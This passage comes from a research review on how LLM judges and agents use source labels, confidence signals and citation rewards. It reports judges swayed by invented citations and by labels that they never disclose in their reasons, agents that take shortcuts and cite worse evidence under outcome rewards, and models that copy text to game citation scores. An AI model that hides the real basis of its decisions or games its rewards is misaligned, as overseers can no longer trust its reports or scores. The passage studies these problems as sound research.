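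*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the early evidence. The researchers had a model insert an invented citation into one of two otherwise unchanged answers, then counted how often a judge kept its original verdict. Judges sometimes change their verdict even when the answers stay the same, so the researchers also measured how often each judge kept its verdict when the same comparison was repeated. The table shows four of their six judges.

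| Judge | Same verdict on plain repetition | Same verdict after an invented citation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% | 24.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% | 13.8 points |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% | 5.0 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% | 1.0 point |

The citation test used 150 comparisons from a larger set, so the two columns may not match exactly. Still, invented references clearly changed some judges' verdicts, much as random citations raised trust among people who didn't check them. Invented web addresses had less effect than invented quotations or books. In the examples Ye and colleagues examined, the judges gave the citation as a reason for their choice.

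Hedged wording could have an even larger effect. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) asked LLM judges whether a model's answer to a question was correct, given a reference answer. In some versions, the model's answer contained a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". On 844 correct answers from GPT-4, the hedge reduced Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 95.0% to 47.8% and GPT-4o's from 92.7% to 73.7%. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy rose slightly, from 86.5% to 88.5%.

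A hedge can be useful evidence when the judge has no other way to tell whether an answer is right, but here the judge had the reference answer, so the hedge added nothing. Human judges' accuracy barely changed, at 87.3% on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones, although the researchers tested them on only 100 questions.

A judge model's bias against hedging could easily penalize a model for being honest about its uncertainty. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.6% of the time. That rate fell to 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers.

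These 2024 results are now mostly of historical interest, because developers have replaced most of the models used as judges. Later experiments with labels found the same kind of weakness but a different pattern in the reasons the judges gave. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) attached invented labels to pairs of answers and then swapped the labels. On 100 pairs of factual explanations, GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when that answer was attributed to an expert and the other to an unknown source. With the labels reversed, it chose those same answers 44% of the time, a shift of 18 points. Labels that dated one answer to 2025 and the other to 1950 produced a shift of 30 points. Neither GPT-4o nor Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned a label in any of its reasons.

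*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with six judges, found a shift of up to 45 points towards an answer labeled as human over one labeled as machine-written. The judges mentioned these labels in at most 2% of their reasons. Some of the GPT-4o figures are the same as in the earlier paper, so the follow-up isn't an independent check on that model. With only 100 pairs per test, a shift of a few points could be due to chance.

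Some labels worked differently. Labels giving the author's gender had no consistent effect, and no judge mentioned them. Labels that called the author educated or uneducated had large effects, and some judges mentioned them. Qwen3-235B referred to them in 76% of its reasons when judging factual explanations but in only 13% when judging short stories, although the labels shifted its choices on the stories by 74 points.

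An old date can be a fair reason to doubt a factual explanation, and so can an unknown author if the judge doesn't know the subject. Either is harder to defend as a reason to prefer one short story over another. In both cases, the label's influence is hard to catch because the judge doesn't mention it, and a person who checks the judge's reasons will find only comments on things like clarity and completeness.

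### Rules that software enforces

The model could follow, partly follow or ignore each label discussed so far. Software can instead use provenance to control permissions, allowing an action only if its inputs came from approved sources.

Suppose the furniture factory has moved to a new warehouse and requires the delivery address on every order to come from its current address book. The agent reads an old packing slip and puts the former warehouse's address on the hinge order. The software has recorded where the address came from. Before submitting the order, it compares that record with the rule, stops the order, and prompts for an address from the address book. The check works the same way regardless of how much weight the model gave the packing slip or whether the slip was marked "current" at the top.

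Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, review two systems that work on roughly this principle. CaMeL derives the agent's sequence of tool calls from the user's request, so that text the agent reads later can't change it. It also tracks the flow of data and applies rules to it. Progent lets developers write rules about which tool calls an agent may make and what information it may put in them, and its guarantees cover only what those rules cover.

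Neither system protects the model's judgment, which Qu and colleagues treat as a separate requirement. They express it as

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

Here q is the user's request, d is the material the agent must read, δ is an irrelevant addition to that material, and J is the agent's decision. If the buyer asks for the best hinge supplier and one supplier adds a line of self-praise to its brochure, the recommendation should stay the same. A provenance rule can't ensure this, because the brochure is a permitted source and the agent makes no forbidden tool call. Swapping the labels on the short stories tested the same requirement, and the judges failed it.

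A rule also can't detect errors in an approved source. If nobody has updated the address book, the software will accept the old address. Rules also work much better for specific fields, such as an address, than for open questions, such as which supplier is most reliable.

Enforced rules need an accurate provenance record, but not a provenance display or a model that understands the record. The factory could use these rules to let the agent place more orders without involving the buyer, so they are another way for agents to benefit from the data behind a display. The buyer also benefits if the software shows her why it stopped an order.

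### Ignored or misused

Models ignored their sources in few of these experiments, since source labels changed scores, actions and verdicts. The closest case is the impossible statistics, where including numbers made a large difference but their validity mattered little.

In most of these findings, the models misused the information they were shown. They gave weight to statistics that couldn't be true, to a second copy of the same table, and to labels on stories that they could have judged by reading. "Misused" is too harsh for Liao and colleagues' audit, in which the models underused the labels, which mostly moved actions in the right direction but not far enough.

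Because models respond to source information, deleting it would probably make an ordering agent worse and a model that judges finished answers better. A developer could reasonably keep source labels in the agent's input, remove author names and dates from what the judge reads, and have software enforce the rules about addresses and payments.

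## Experiments on agents that act on their own confidence

Source labels can help an agent weigh its evidence, but they don't show how likely the agent is to make a mistake. Rereading the contract can't show the ordering agent this either, so confidence is the checking component most likely to be as useful to an agent as to a buyer. The test is whether agents that act on their confidence make fewer mistakes, or do less work, than agents that don't.

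### Answering directly or using a tool

The simplest way to act on confidence is a gate, which lets the agent go ahead only if its confidence score is above a threshold. The Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent (UALA), the method by Han and colleagues (2024) mentioned earlier, uses a gate to choose between answering directly and using tools. The developer sets the threshold using a small calibration set of questions.

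Lin and colleagues say the gate avoids unnecessary tool calls and keeps misleading outside information away from a model that could already answer correctly.

Suppose the ordering agent keeps notes on past orders. It can answer a question about delivery from its notes or search the company's files again. The notes may be out of date, but the search sometimes returns an old contract. A developer tries both on 100 past questions, with these invented results:

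| Confidence in the answer from notes | Questions | Right from notes | Right after a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 40 | 38 | 36 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 24 | 27 |
| Below 0.7 | 30 | 12 | 27 |

An agent that always searches gets 90 answers right with 100 searches. An agent that searches only when its confidence is below 0.9 gets 92 right with 60 searches. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 gives 89 right answers with 30 searches, which a developer may prefer if searches are slow.

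The fair comparison is with an agent that also makes 60 searches but picks the questions at random. That agent would get about 84 right (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 74), so the confidence signal accounts for about eight of the 92 right answers. Those eight are the signal's contribution to A, the agent's gain in the earlier model.

Newer work shows that one threshold often isn't enough. Lin and colleagues describe a system by Jia and colleagues (2026) that answers directly if the risk of error is low, searches if it isn't, and declines to answer if the risk is still too high after the search. The developer has to set both thresholds together because only questions that are hard for the model reach the search. Xuan and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's confidence that it needs a tool and its confidence in its final answer can be wrong in different directions. For example, the agent could be too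 sure that it needs to search and not sure enough of its answer, so correcting one could make the other worse.

### Abstaining, asking and replanning

When searching doesn't help, the agent can abstain or ask somebody. The right threshold then depends on the losses from mistakes and from questions. Suppose, as before, that a wrong delivery date loses the factory 100 minutes, and that asking the buyer takes five minutes of her time. If she always knew the answer, the agent should ask whenever its chance of error was above 5%. Chow published a rule with this logic in 1970 for classifiers that can decline to answer. If the buyer is wrong 3% of the time, asking loses eight minutes on average (5 + 0.03 × 100), so the agent should ask only when its chance of error is above 8%.

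The agent also needs to know why it is unsure. If the buyer writes "order the usual hinges" and the factory regularly uses two kinds, searching the contract won't show which she meant. If the agent doesn't know the delivery term, the buyer may not know it either, and asking her would then waste her time. The agent can't tell these cases apart from a single confidence score of 0.62. Lin and colleagues describe a method by Deng and colleagues (2026) that chooses the question whose answer should most reduce the agent's uncertainty about what the user wants. The agent asks it only if the expected reduction is worth the interruption.

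KnowNo, a 2023 system for robots, lists every action whose score passes a threshold set on past examples. If the list has one action, the robot carries it out, and if it has several, the robot asks for help. The threshold guarantees that the list contains the right action in a chosen share of tasks on average, such as 95%, provided that new tasks resemble the past examples.

Whether an agent should check its work depends on how much a mistake would lose and how long the check takes, as well as how likely the mistake is. Suppose the agent has a 20% chance of opening the wrong file and, later, a 20% chance of submitting the wrong order. Closing a wrong file takes a minute, so a check that always catches the mistake saves 0.2 minutes on average. Submitting the wrong order loses 100 minutes, so the same check saves 20 minutes on average. If the check takes two minutes, the agent should make it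 only before submitting. Lin and colleagues call the difference in expected results between stepping in and carrying on the "intervention advantage". This measure extends the rule for when the buyer should check an answer, p × L × c > k, to other actions, including dropping a plan and making a new one.

Replanning works best before the agent has done anything it can't undo. While it is still comparing suppliers, it can easily start again. Once a supplier has cut hinges to size, a new plan may only limit the damage. If the agent's confidence falls only after it has placed the order, the signal may be accurate but too late to prevent that damage.

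### Raising and lowering a model's confidence

A gate acts on confidence because a developer built it to. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a model's own confidence affects its choices, using GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions with four options. The researchers took the probability that the model gave to its chosen option and used a separate set of questions to adjust it to match accuracy more closely. They then asked the original 1,000 questions again with a fifth option, not answering, although every question had a right answer.

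GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted whether it would abstain in the second. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily a search could find relevant text. At 77% confidence, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain.

GPT-4o was not very good at choosing when to abstain, however. It was right on 63.7% of questions when it had to answer. With the option to abstain, it was right on 30.0%, wrong on 13.4% and abstained on 56.6%. For every 100 questions, abstaining avoided about 23 wrong answers but lost about 34 right ones. Abstaining equally often at random would have avoided about 21 and lost about 36. The confidence score was a much better guide, since it was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 90% of the time. Software that used this score to decide when to abstain would probably have done better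 than the model did.

To test for causation, the researchers changed Gemma's internal activity directly through activation steering, which adds a direction to a model's activity while it processes a new question. To find the direction, they averaged Gemma's activity over 25 questions on which it strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining, and over 25 on which the preference was weak, then took the difference between the two averages.

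On 500 other questions, Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time without steering. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered changed much less, from 59.2% to 53.7%. The researchers attributed about 67% of the effect to a shift in probability between the real answers and the abstention option, and 26% to a change in how Gemma turned its confidence into a decision.

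This is strong evidence that the activity they changed affects abstention, but weaker evidence that it represents confidence in the answer. The researchers chose the two groups of questions partly by how likely Gemma was to abstain, because steering directions normally come from the setting in which researchers will use them. The direction may therefore include a plain tendency to abstain. The 67% figure has a similar problem, because it partly measures the probability of abstaining. A direction taken from questions without an abstention option would make a cleaner test.

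Kumaran and colleagues also told the models to abstain below a confidence threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was far more cautious than instructed. With a threshold of 46%, it still abstained about half the time when it was 80% confident. Gemma rarely abstained under the same wording, so the researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best. A developer who writes "ask the buyer if you are less than 80% sure" in a prompt can't assume that the agent will follow that threshold.

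The researchers separately asked each model to rate its confidence in words, from "no chance" to "almost certain". These ratings were worse than the adjusted probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but adding them to the probabilities improved the prediction of abstention in all four models. Neither the percentage that a product displays nor the probability behind the answer fully explains the decision to abstain.

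The experiment used no tools and allowed no written reasoning, so it shows how confidence can affect a single choice, while an order depends on many choices.

### Twenty steps at 95%

Suppose an order takes 20 steps, each step is right 95% of the time, and one wrong step makes the whole order wrong. If errors are independent, about 36% of orders (0.95²⁰) will be correct. With the same 95% accuracy per step, that share could be very different if errors tend to fall in the same orders.

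| How the errors fall | Chance that all 20 steps are right |
|---|---|
| Never two errors in the same order | 0% |
| Independent errors | 36% |
| 80% of orders are easier (97% per step) and 20% are harder (87%) | 45% |
| 90% of orders are easy (99% per step) and 10% are very hard (59%) | 74% |
| All errors in the same 5% of orders | 95% |

In every row, a confidence of 95% is perfectly calibrated for the average step, but, as in the earlier two-step example, it doesn't determine the chance of getting the whole order right. Per-step guarantees have the same weakness. If a method like KnowNo guarantees 95% success at each of 20 steps and nothing is known about how its failures coincide, the guaranteed success rate for the whole task is 1 − 20 × 0.05, or zero.

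Lin and colleagues measured how errors are distributed in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent carries out tasks. The simulator's planner calculates how many actions remain, and they counted a step as correct if it didn't increase that number. For an agent built on Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49.0% chance of completing them without an error, but the actual chance was 62.2%. Over 50 steps, the figures were 13.9% and 27.4%. Errors clustered even among repeated attempts at the same game, so differences in difficulty between games can't fully explain the clustering, and one mistake seems to lead to others.

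Because errors cluster, multiplying the confidence for each step gives too low an estimate of success, but overconfidence at each step can more than cancel this out. If the ordering agent claims 95% confidence per step but is right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it has a 12% chance of a correct order, not the 36% it would calculate. In another of Lin and colleagues' experiments, a model answered four questions in a row. Its average calibration error was 16 to 20 points on single questions and 36 to 53 points for the whole chain when the researchers multiplied its stated confidences.

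### Stated confidence during real runs

An alternative is to ask the agent at each step how likely the whole task is to succeed. Lin and colleagues did this with four models. Two answered 300 HotpotQA questions, with at most six steps per question, and the other two worked on ALFWorld tasks, with up to 50 steps per task. As a baseline, they used a forecast based only on how many steps the agent had taken. The table compares the agents' stated chance of success with their actual success rate.

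| Model and task | Tasks completed | Early gap (stated minus actual) | Late gap (stated minus actual) | Which better separated successes from failures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 65.7% | −9.6 points | +28.6 points | No clear difference |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 71.7% | +24.5 points | +60.8 points | Stated confidence |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51.4% | −11.7 points | +42.0 points | Step count |
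| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 31.7% | +30.1 points | +83.2 points | Step count |

All four agents were overconfident late in their runs. Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 measurements, but the others rest on many more.

Counting steps works well in ALFWorld because successful runs tend to end early, while failed ones continue towards the 50-step limit. Llama's forecasts rose as runs went on, from an average of roughly 60% early on to at least 83% near the end (implied by a late gap of 83.2 points), when very few of the remaining runs succeeded. Across all steps, its forecast was higher for a success than for a failure only 29% of the time, which is worse than guessing, while step count ranked the two correctly 77% of the time.

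A single average can hide this pattern. Qwen2.5-32B had an overall calibration error of 12.5 points on HotpotQA, but its forecasts were 16.6 points too low at the first step and 32.0 points too high at the sixth. Fitting one correction to all the forecasts reduced the overall error to 2.8 points but hardly changed the late overconfidence. A developer who saw only the 2.8-point figure would trust the ordering agent most just before it submits the order, when its forecast is least reliable.

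The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because the researchers fitted the step-count forecast to past results but used the agents' stated confidence without adjustment. That could explain why the step-count forecast was better calibrated, but not why it was better at separating successes from failures in ALFWorld. Three of the four models are also fairly small, and the forecasts from the strongest, Gemini, were informative.

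These poor results concern the confidence agents state when asked, which is the easiest signal to collect and to show a buyer. They don't rule out better signals. Lin and colleagues point to Holistic Trajectory Calibration, by Zhang and colleagues (2026), which trains a simple model on features of the agent's whole run. It produced well-calibrated and informative estimates across eight benchmarks.

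The ALFWorld runs also show why a gate has to act early. In runs with an error, Qwen3.5-9B made its first one about 35% of the way through, and its stated confidence in that action averaged 86%. A gate set at 80% would probably have missed many of these errors. In 60% of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been, measured by the length of the remaining plan, but only 10% of them ended in success. Hard tasks produce more errors and more failures, so the first error may not have caused all the failures.

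### Confidence laundering

So far, the agent that estimates its confidence has also been the one that acts on it, but many systems divide this work between agents. Suppose one agent at the factory finds the delivery term and another places the order. The first agent is uncertain which of two contracts applies, settles on "ten working days" and passes that on. The second agent receives the same value it would have received if there had been only one contract, with no sign that the first was uncertain.

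Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, use the term "confidence laundering" for cases where an uncertain decision becomes a valid tool call, search query or fluent answer, and the next component relies on it more than is warranted. In their example, an agent chooses between three search queries. It sends the same query whether it gives them probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2% or of 36%, 34% and 30%, so the search tool receives nothing that distinguishes a firm choice from a near tie.

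The next component can re-estimate the risk itself. Shi and colleagues accept that this is useful, but point out that an estimate based only on the query has to be the same in both cases. Their argument is weaker when the next component has its own evidence. For example, an ordering agent that opens the current contract and finds ten working days doesn't need to be told that the other agent was uncertain.

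Shi and colleagues also compared several models with and without an uncertainty signal from the previous step, and overconfidence was lower with the signal in every model. But as with people, a signal that lowered the next agent's confidence in everything would also reduce overconfidence, so the system's final decisions would be a better test.

### Passing on doubt as text, numbers or hidden states

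The finding agent could pass on its uncertainty as a score or a sentence. Shi and colleagues prefer a third form, which they call latent uncertainty. This is information taken from the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes before writing each word.

They argue that a score condenses too much information. It can show that "ten working days" is risky, but not whether the problem is an unclear request, a weak search result or two conflicting contracts, each of which needs a different response. A sentence can name the problem, but what it conveys depends on its wording, and it may leave something out.

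They tested the forms on a small model, Qwen-1.5B, which answered HotpotQA questions using web search. For each question, they collected 20 answers and grouped them by meaning. A question counted as uncertain if its answers were spread over many meanings. They then measured how well one could identify the uncertain questions from what the model passed on.

| Passed on with the answer | Uncertain question scored above a stable one | Questions classified correctly |
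|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.8% | 70.3% |
| A score | 66.7% | 76.7% |
| A description in words | 78.5% | 79.2% |
| Hidden states | 87.4% | 89.3% |

Hidden states clearly did best, but the experiment doesn't show that scores in general are a poor way to convey uncertainty. The score in the table did badly because it was less accurate than other possible scores. The researchers decided which questions were uncertain from how widely the 20 answers were spread, which they measured as a single number. Passing on that number would have identified the uncertain questions almost perfectly, though it would have required generating 20 answers.

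The last column is also less impressive than it looks. By one of the paper's cut-offs, about 79% of the questions were highly uncertain. If the classification used a similar cut-off, always guessing "uncertain" would have done as well as the description in words. More importantly, the experiment measured whether information about uncertainty was preserved in the handoff, not whether the next agent made better decisions with it.

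To pass on hidden states, a developer also needs access to the inside of the model, which companies that sell models over the internet often don't give, and a receiving model that can use them. The developer could convert the hidden states into a score, add a few vectors derived from them to the next model's input, or hand over part of the internal activity itself. The later options preserve more information but are harder for people to interpret, and Shi and colleagues recommend adding a readable summary when someone needs to inspect the work.

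### Keeping the signal and dropping the display

None of these uses of confidence needs the buyer's yellow shading, so a developer can remove it and keep the signal. Spending on better confidence estimates would therefore raise A as well as H. If hidden states turn out to be the best way to convey doubt, research on them might not help the buyer unless someone also translates them into something she can read.

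If an agent sends the orders it is unsure about to a person for review, she can benefit without seeing a confidence score. Suppose the agent would get ten of 100 orders wrong, and it sends her 20 orders that include eight of those ten. If she catches all eight, only two mistakes get through, and she has checked a fifth of the orders. While she is reviewing an order, a percentage would be less useful to her than a note explaining the problem, such as that two contracts disagree, with links to both.

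The agent was confident about the two remaining mistaken orders, so the gate never shows them to her. A stricter threshold might catch one of them, but the agent would ask her more questions. To find the rest, she would have to check some of the orders the agent didn't ask about, and she would still need the citations and the provenance record to do that.

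## Experiments that train models with citation and confidence rewards

An agent can check source labels or its own confidence scores while it works on a task. Developers can also use these labels and scores during training to decide which of a model's attempts to reinforce. The model may retain what it learns this way even in a product that never shows anyone a source.

In 2021 OpenAI trained WebGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that searched the web and collected quotations to support its answers. Human raters compared pairs of answers, and OpenAI used their choices to train the model. The quotations were partly for the raters, who would otherwise have had to research every question themselves. GopherCite, which DeepMind introduced in 2022, also backed its answers with quoted passages. Raters judged whether each passage supported the answer, and DeepMind used their judgments to train the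 model. An agent built on such a model would still benefit from the raters' checking after they had finished.

Newer training runs often use a model judge instead of human raters. A model judge costs much less, but invented references and irrelevant labels can bias its ratings.

### A reward for connected evidence

The simplest way to train a search agent is with an outcome reward, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chaining the Evidence* that this gives a correct answer the same reward whether it came from careful research, a shortcut or a lucky guess. For example, an agent might have to name the port a company ships from, knowing only that the company bought a hinge maker founded by a former clockmaker. An agent that guesses the country's biggest port may well be right and earn the full reward.

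Their method, Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR), also scores the evidence. On the port question it would work like this:

1. Before training, a language model splits the question into single facts with placeholders for the unknown names. A clockmaker founded company A, A makes hinges, company B bought A, and B ships from port C.
2. After each attempt, a judge model checks whether the agent's final response names A, B and C. Any fact with a missing name fails.
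3. Software collects what the agent saw on the pages it cited, up to a limit of 20 pages. The judge decides whether this text supports each remaining fact.
4. Software starts from port C and follows the supported facts from one name to the next. Facts that it can't reach don't count.

The last step stops the agent from citing just any hinge maker founded by a clockmaker. If the cited pages don't show that B bought A, the facts about A aren't connected to the port, so only one of the four facts counts, however well the agent cited the others.

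The evidence score is the share of facts that pass every check. Zhang and colleagues combine it with the outcome reward:

R = (1 − α)R_o + αR_oR̂_r

R_o is the outcome reward, and α is 0.3. R̂_r is the evidence score divided by the best evidence score among all attempts at the same question. The table below applies the formula to three invented attempts.

| Attempt | Facts that count | Scaled evidence score | Reward |
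|---|---|---|---|
| Right port, complete evidence | 4 of 4 | 1.0 | 0.7 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 1.00 |
| Right port, half the evidence | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 |
| Wrong port | Any number | Any | 0 |

A reward of 1.00 doesn't always mean complete evidence, because the score is relative. If no attempt supported more than two facts, a right answer with two supported facts would get the full reward.

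The difference between 1.00 and 0.85 can have a large effect on training because the method compares attempts at the same question by subtracting their average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If every attempt is right, an outcome reward gives them all the same score and the model learns nothing from that question. With CaRR, two right attempts with rewards of 1.00 and 0.85 become +1 and −1, so the model learns to prefer the better-supported one.

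Zhang and colleagues trained models with 4 and 30 billion parameters on 2,234 synthetic questions, then tested the models on several benchmarks, including BrowseComp, whose questions require long searches for obscure facts. The table shows the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy under two limits on how much text it could process.

| Training | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example searches only | 12.2% | 20.5% |
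| Imitation, then outcome reward | 16.0% | 18.9% |
| Imitation, then outcome and citation-aware reward | 17.9% | 24.8% |

The outcome reward improved the agent's performance at 64,000 tokens, the limit used during reinforcement learning, but slightly hurt it at twice that limit. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the agent taking shortcuts. It made fewer tool calls as training went on, and in their case studies it tended to settle on an answer that fitted the last few clues without checking the rest. With the citation-aware reward, tool calls fell at first and then kept rising.

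Outcome training also made the citations worse. Zhang and colleagues compared the three versions on BrowseComp questions that all of them answered correctly, each containing about ten facts. After imitation alone, the agent's cited pages supported an average of 6.2 facts. Outcome training reduced this to 5.3, while the citation-aware reward raised it to 6.6. The drop is a mild example of what Ought had warned about, that the parts of a system can lose their meaning when developers train it on one final score.

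### Which check helped

CaRR also rewards naming the hidden companies and connecting the facts, so the gain from 18.9% to 24.8% doesn't show that citations made the difference. Zhang and colleagues removed some of the checks and retrained the 4-billion-parameter model. The last column averages the model's accuracy on BrowseComp and three other collections.

| Reward | BrowseComp | Average of four collections |
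|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 14.7% | 28.7% |
| Full CaRR | 17.5% | 36.6% |
| CaRR without the naming check | 16.5% | 34.3% |
| CaRR without the connection check | 15.1% | 31.9% |
| CaRR with evidence rewards for wrong answers too | 13.3% | 27.1% |

None of these runs removed only the citation check, so its contribution is unknown. The version without the connection check still rewarded names and cited support, and it kept about three of the eight points gained on average. Checking the connections accounted for most of the rest. On BrowseComp alone, the version without that check scored only 0.4 points higher than outcome training, which is too little to mean much. A version with α set to 0.1 did worse on BrowseComp than one with no evidence reward, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

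The missing experiment would keep the naming and connection checks but let the judge use every page the agent had opened, cited or not. If accuracy stayed the same, the agent's improvement would have come from gathering evidence, and the citations would only have shown the judge where to look. This explanation seems quite likely to me, but no published comparison here settles it.

### Naming passages before answering

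An agent reading one long file can also need several pieces of evidence. Suppose the safe date for the hinge order depends on clause 7, an amendment, the holiday calendar and the factory's deadline. If the agent misses one and gets the date wrong, a reward based only on the final answer doesn't show which one it missed.

Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026), in *LongRLVR*, turn this problem into a mathematical argument. Their model reads a document divided into numbered passages, lists the ones it considers relevant, and then answers. Suppose it lists each of the four needed passages with probability 0.2, independently, and answers correctly only if it has listed all four. The training signal for listing the amendment is the rise in expected reward as the model becomes slightly more inclined to list it. With an answer-only reward, the signal is

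0.2 × (1 − 0.2) × 0.2³ ≈ 0.0013

The last factor is the chance that the model has also listed the other three passages. Without them, listing the amendment makes no difference to the answer. A separate reward of 0.25 for each needed passage would add

0.25 × 0.2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.04

to the signal, about 31 times as much. Chen and colleagues call the problem with answer-only rewards a vanishing gradient. It doesn't arise when one passage is enough, because the signal then doesn't depend on any others.

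The proof assumes that the expected answer reward depends only on which needed passages the model lists. But the model has the whole document in its input, so it can use the amendment without listing it, much as the models tested by Buchmann and Gurevych used documents they didn't cite. The proof is therefore a better explanation of why a model might not learn to list its evidence than of why it might not learn to use that evidence.

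A reward for listing needed passages would encourage the model to list everything, so Chen and colleagues use an F-score that combines precision P and recall R but gives recall more weight:

F = 5PR / (4P + R)

If the agent lists five passages and three of them are among the four it needs, P is 0.6, R is 0.75 and F is about 0.71. If it lists all forty passages in a file, R rises to 1, but P falls to 0.1 and F to about 0.36.

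The passage reward is the full F-score when the answer is right and a tenth of it when the answer is wrong. With F at 0.71, a right answer earns 1.71 in total and a wrong one earns 0.07. Chen and colleagues found that this small reward for wrong answers worked better than none, but Zhang and colleagues found that rewarding evidence for wrong answers did harm. The results may differ because Chen and colleagues' training data identifies the needed passages in advance, so even a wrong answer can come with the right evidence. In CaRR, an agent with a wrong answer can earn credit for the evidence that led to that answer.

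The table shows the results for a 14-billion-parameter model on three collections of questions about long documents.

| Training | RULER-QA | LongBench v2 | LongReason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 75.20 | 40.2 | 73.55 |
| Answer reward only | 73.17 | 39.8 | 72.33 |
| Answer and passage rewards | 88.90 | 46.5 | 78.42 |

Chen and colleagues compare their LongBench v2 score of 46.5 with two baselines. Their abstract uses 39.8, the score after answer-only training, while their introduction uses 40.2, the original model's score. The comparison with 39.8 better measures what the passage reward added, though the baselines differ by less than half a point.

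A separate comparison tested each reward alone on a 7-billion-parameter model. With only the answer reward, the model soon stopped improving at listing the needed passages. With only the passage reward, its LongBench v2 score rose quickly but later declined. Learning to find evidence apparently helped the model answer, but it also needed a reward for correct answers.

The passage reward also gave the model more information than the answer reward did. A much larger model wrote the 46,000 training questions and marked the passages needed for each, so part of the gain may come from those extra labels. The reward measures whether the model lists the marked passages, not whether it relies on them.

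### Better citations without better answers

The agents described so far gave short answers that are easy to mark. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write long research reports with citations. Most of its reward came from rubrics, lists of what a good report on the question should contain, which the researchers kept updating during training. They added a separate reward for citations.

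To calculate the citation reward, a judge first scores each claim for support and for the relevance of its sources, and combines the two scores with the harmonic mean. An uncited claim gets full marks if the judge thinks it needs no citation and zero if it does. Suppose a report has four claims:

- One has full support from a relevant source and scores 1.
- One has partial support from a relevant source, and scores 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1), or about 0.67.
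- One needs a citation but has none, and scores 0.
- One needs no citation and scores 1.

The average is about 0.67. It counts for 60% of the citation reward, and the share of cited source numbers that exist counts for the other 40%. If they all exist, the reward is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4, or about 0.8.

Reinforcement learning as a whole improved the reports and their citations. The average score on four collections of research questions rose from 53.9 to 65.6. On the collection with citation scoring, citation precision rose from 65.3% to 90.5% and recall from 51.6% to 71.6%.

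Shao and colleagues tested the effect of the citation reward by splitting training into two runs after 650 steps. One run kept the reward, the other dropped it, and both continued to step 1,300.

| Collection | With citation reward | Without citation reward |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 42.7 | 44.7 |
| ResearchQA | 71.0 | 71.9 |
| ScholarQA | 86.4 | 86.7 |
| DeepResearchBench | 42.1 | 41.4 |
| Average | 60.6 | 61.2 |

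The citation reward made no useful difference to the overall scores in this phase. It may still have helped in the first 650 steps, which both runs shared. The run without the citation reward kept a small reward for including at least one citation, so the experiment didn't test training that ignored citations completely.

In the main training run, the researchers switched off the citation reward after step 650 because it had stopped helping and its many calls to a judge model slowed training a lot. They switched it back on at step 3,350 because citation performance had dropped.

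*DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for the same model, DR Tulu, while the reward was off. Between steps 1,000 and 1,900, its average on three of the collections rose from 66.5 to 68.2, while its citation precision fell from 90.6% to 88.6% and its citation recall from 76.1% to 73.7%. An agent can apparently get better at research while its citations get slightly worse, which fits the decision to bring the reward back. These are small changes, though, between two versions of one model.

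A model trained with a citation reward can also learn bad habits. Shao and colleagues give the example of a model that copies retrieved text word for word, which guarantees that the source supports the claim but makes a poor report. Their updated rubrics can penalise this when it appears. Zhang and colleagues capped the number of cited pages so that an agent couldn't raise its score by citing everything.

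### Provenance inside the reward

Sources can improve training without appearing in the model's output. Zhu and colleagues built their training questions from collections of documents and tracked which documents answered each part of a question. They then wrote the grading rubrics from those parts, whereas the usual method starts with a question and asks a model what a good answer should contain.

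To compare the methods, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the same questions with different rubrics. After 75 steps, the model averaged 67.1 with rubrics built from the tracked documents, 64.8 with rubrics written from the question alone, and 63.3 with rubrics written after a fresh search.

They also tested whether the rubrics could detect errors. For each of 750 reports, they made a copy with three to five false details, such as a wrong date or name. A judge failed to score the original above the altered copy in 6.1% of pairs when it used rubrics based on the tracked documents, and in 13.2% when it used rubrics based on a fresh search. The provenance record was useful here for training, and neither a reader nor the finished agent needed to see it.

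Their model's reward also included citation quality, with a weight of 0.2. All the versions in the rubric comparison kept that weight, so the comparison doesn't show what the citation reward added.

### Training a model to admit doubt

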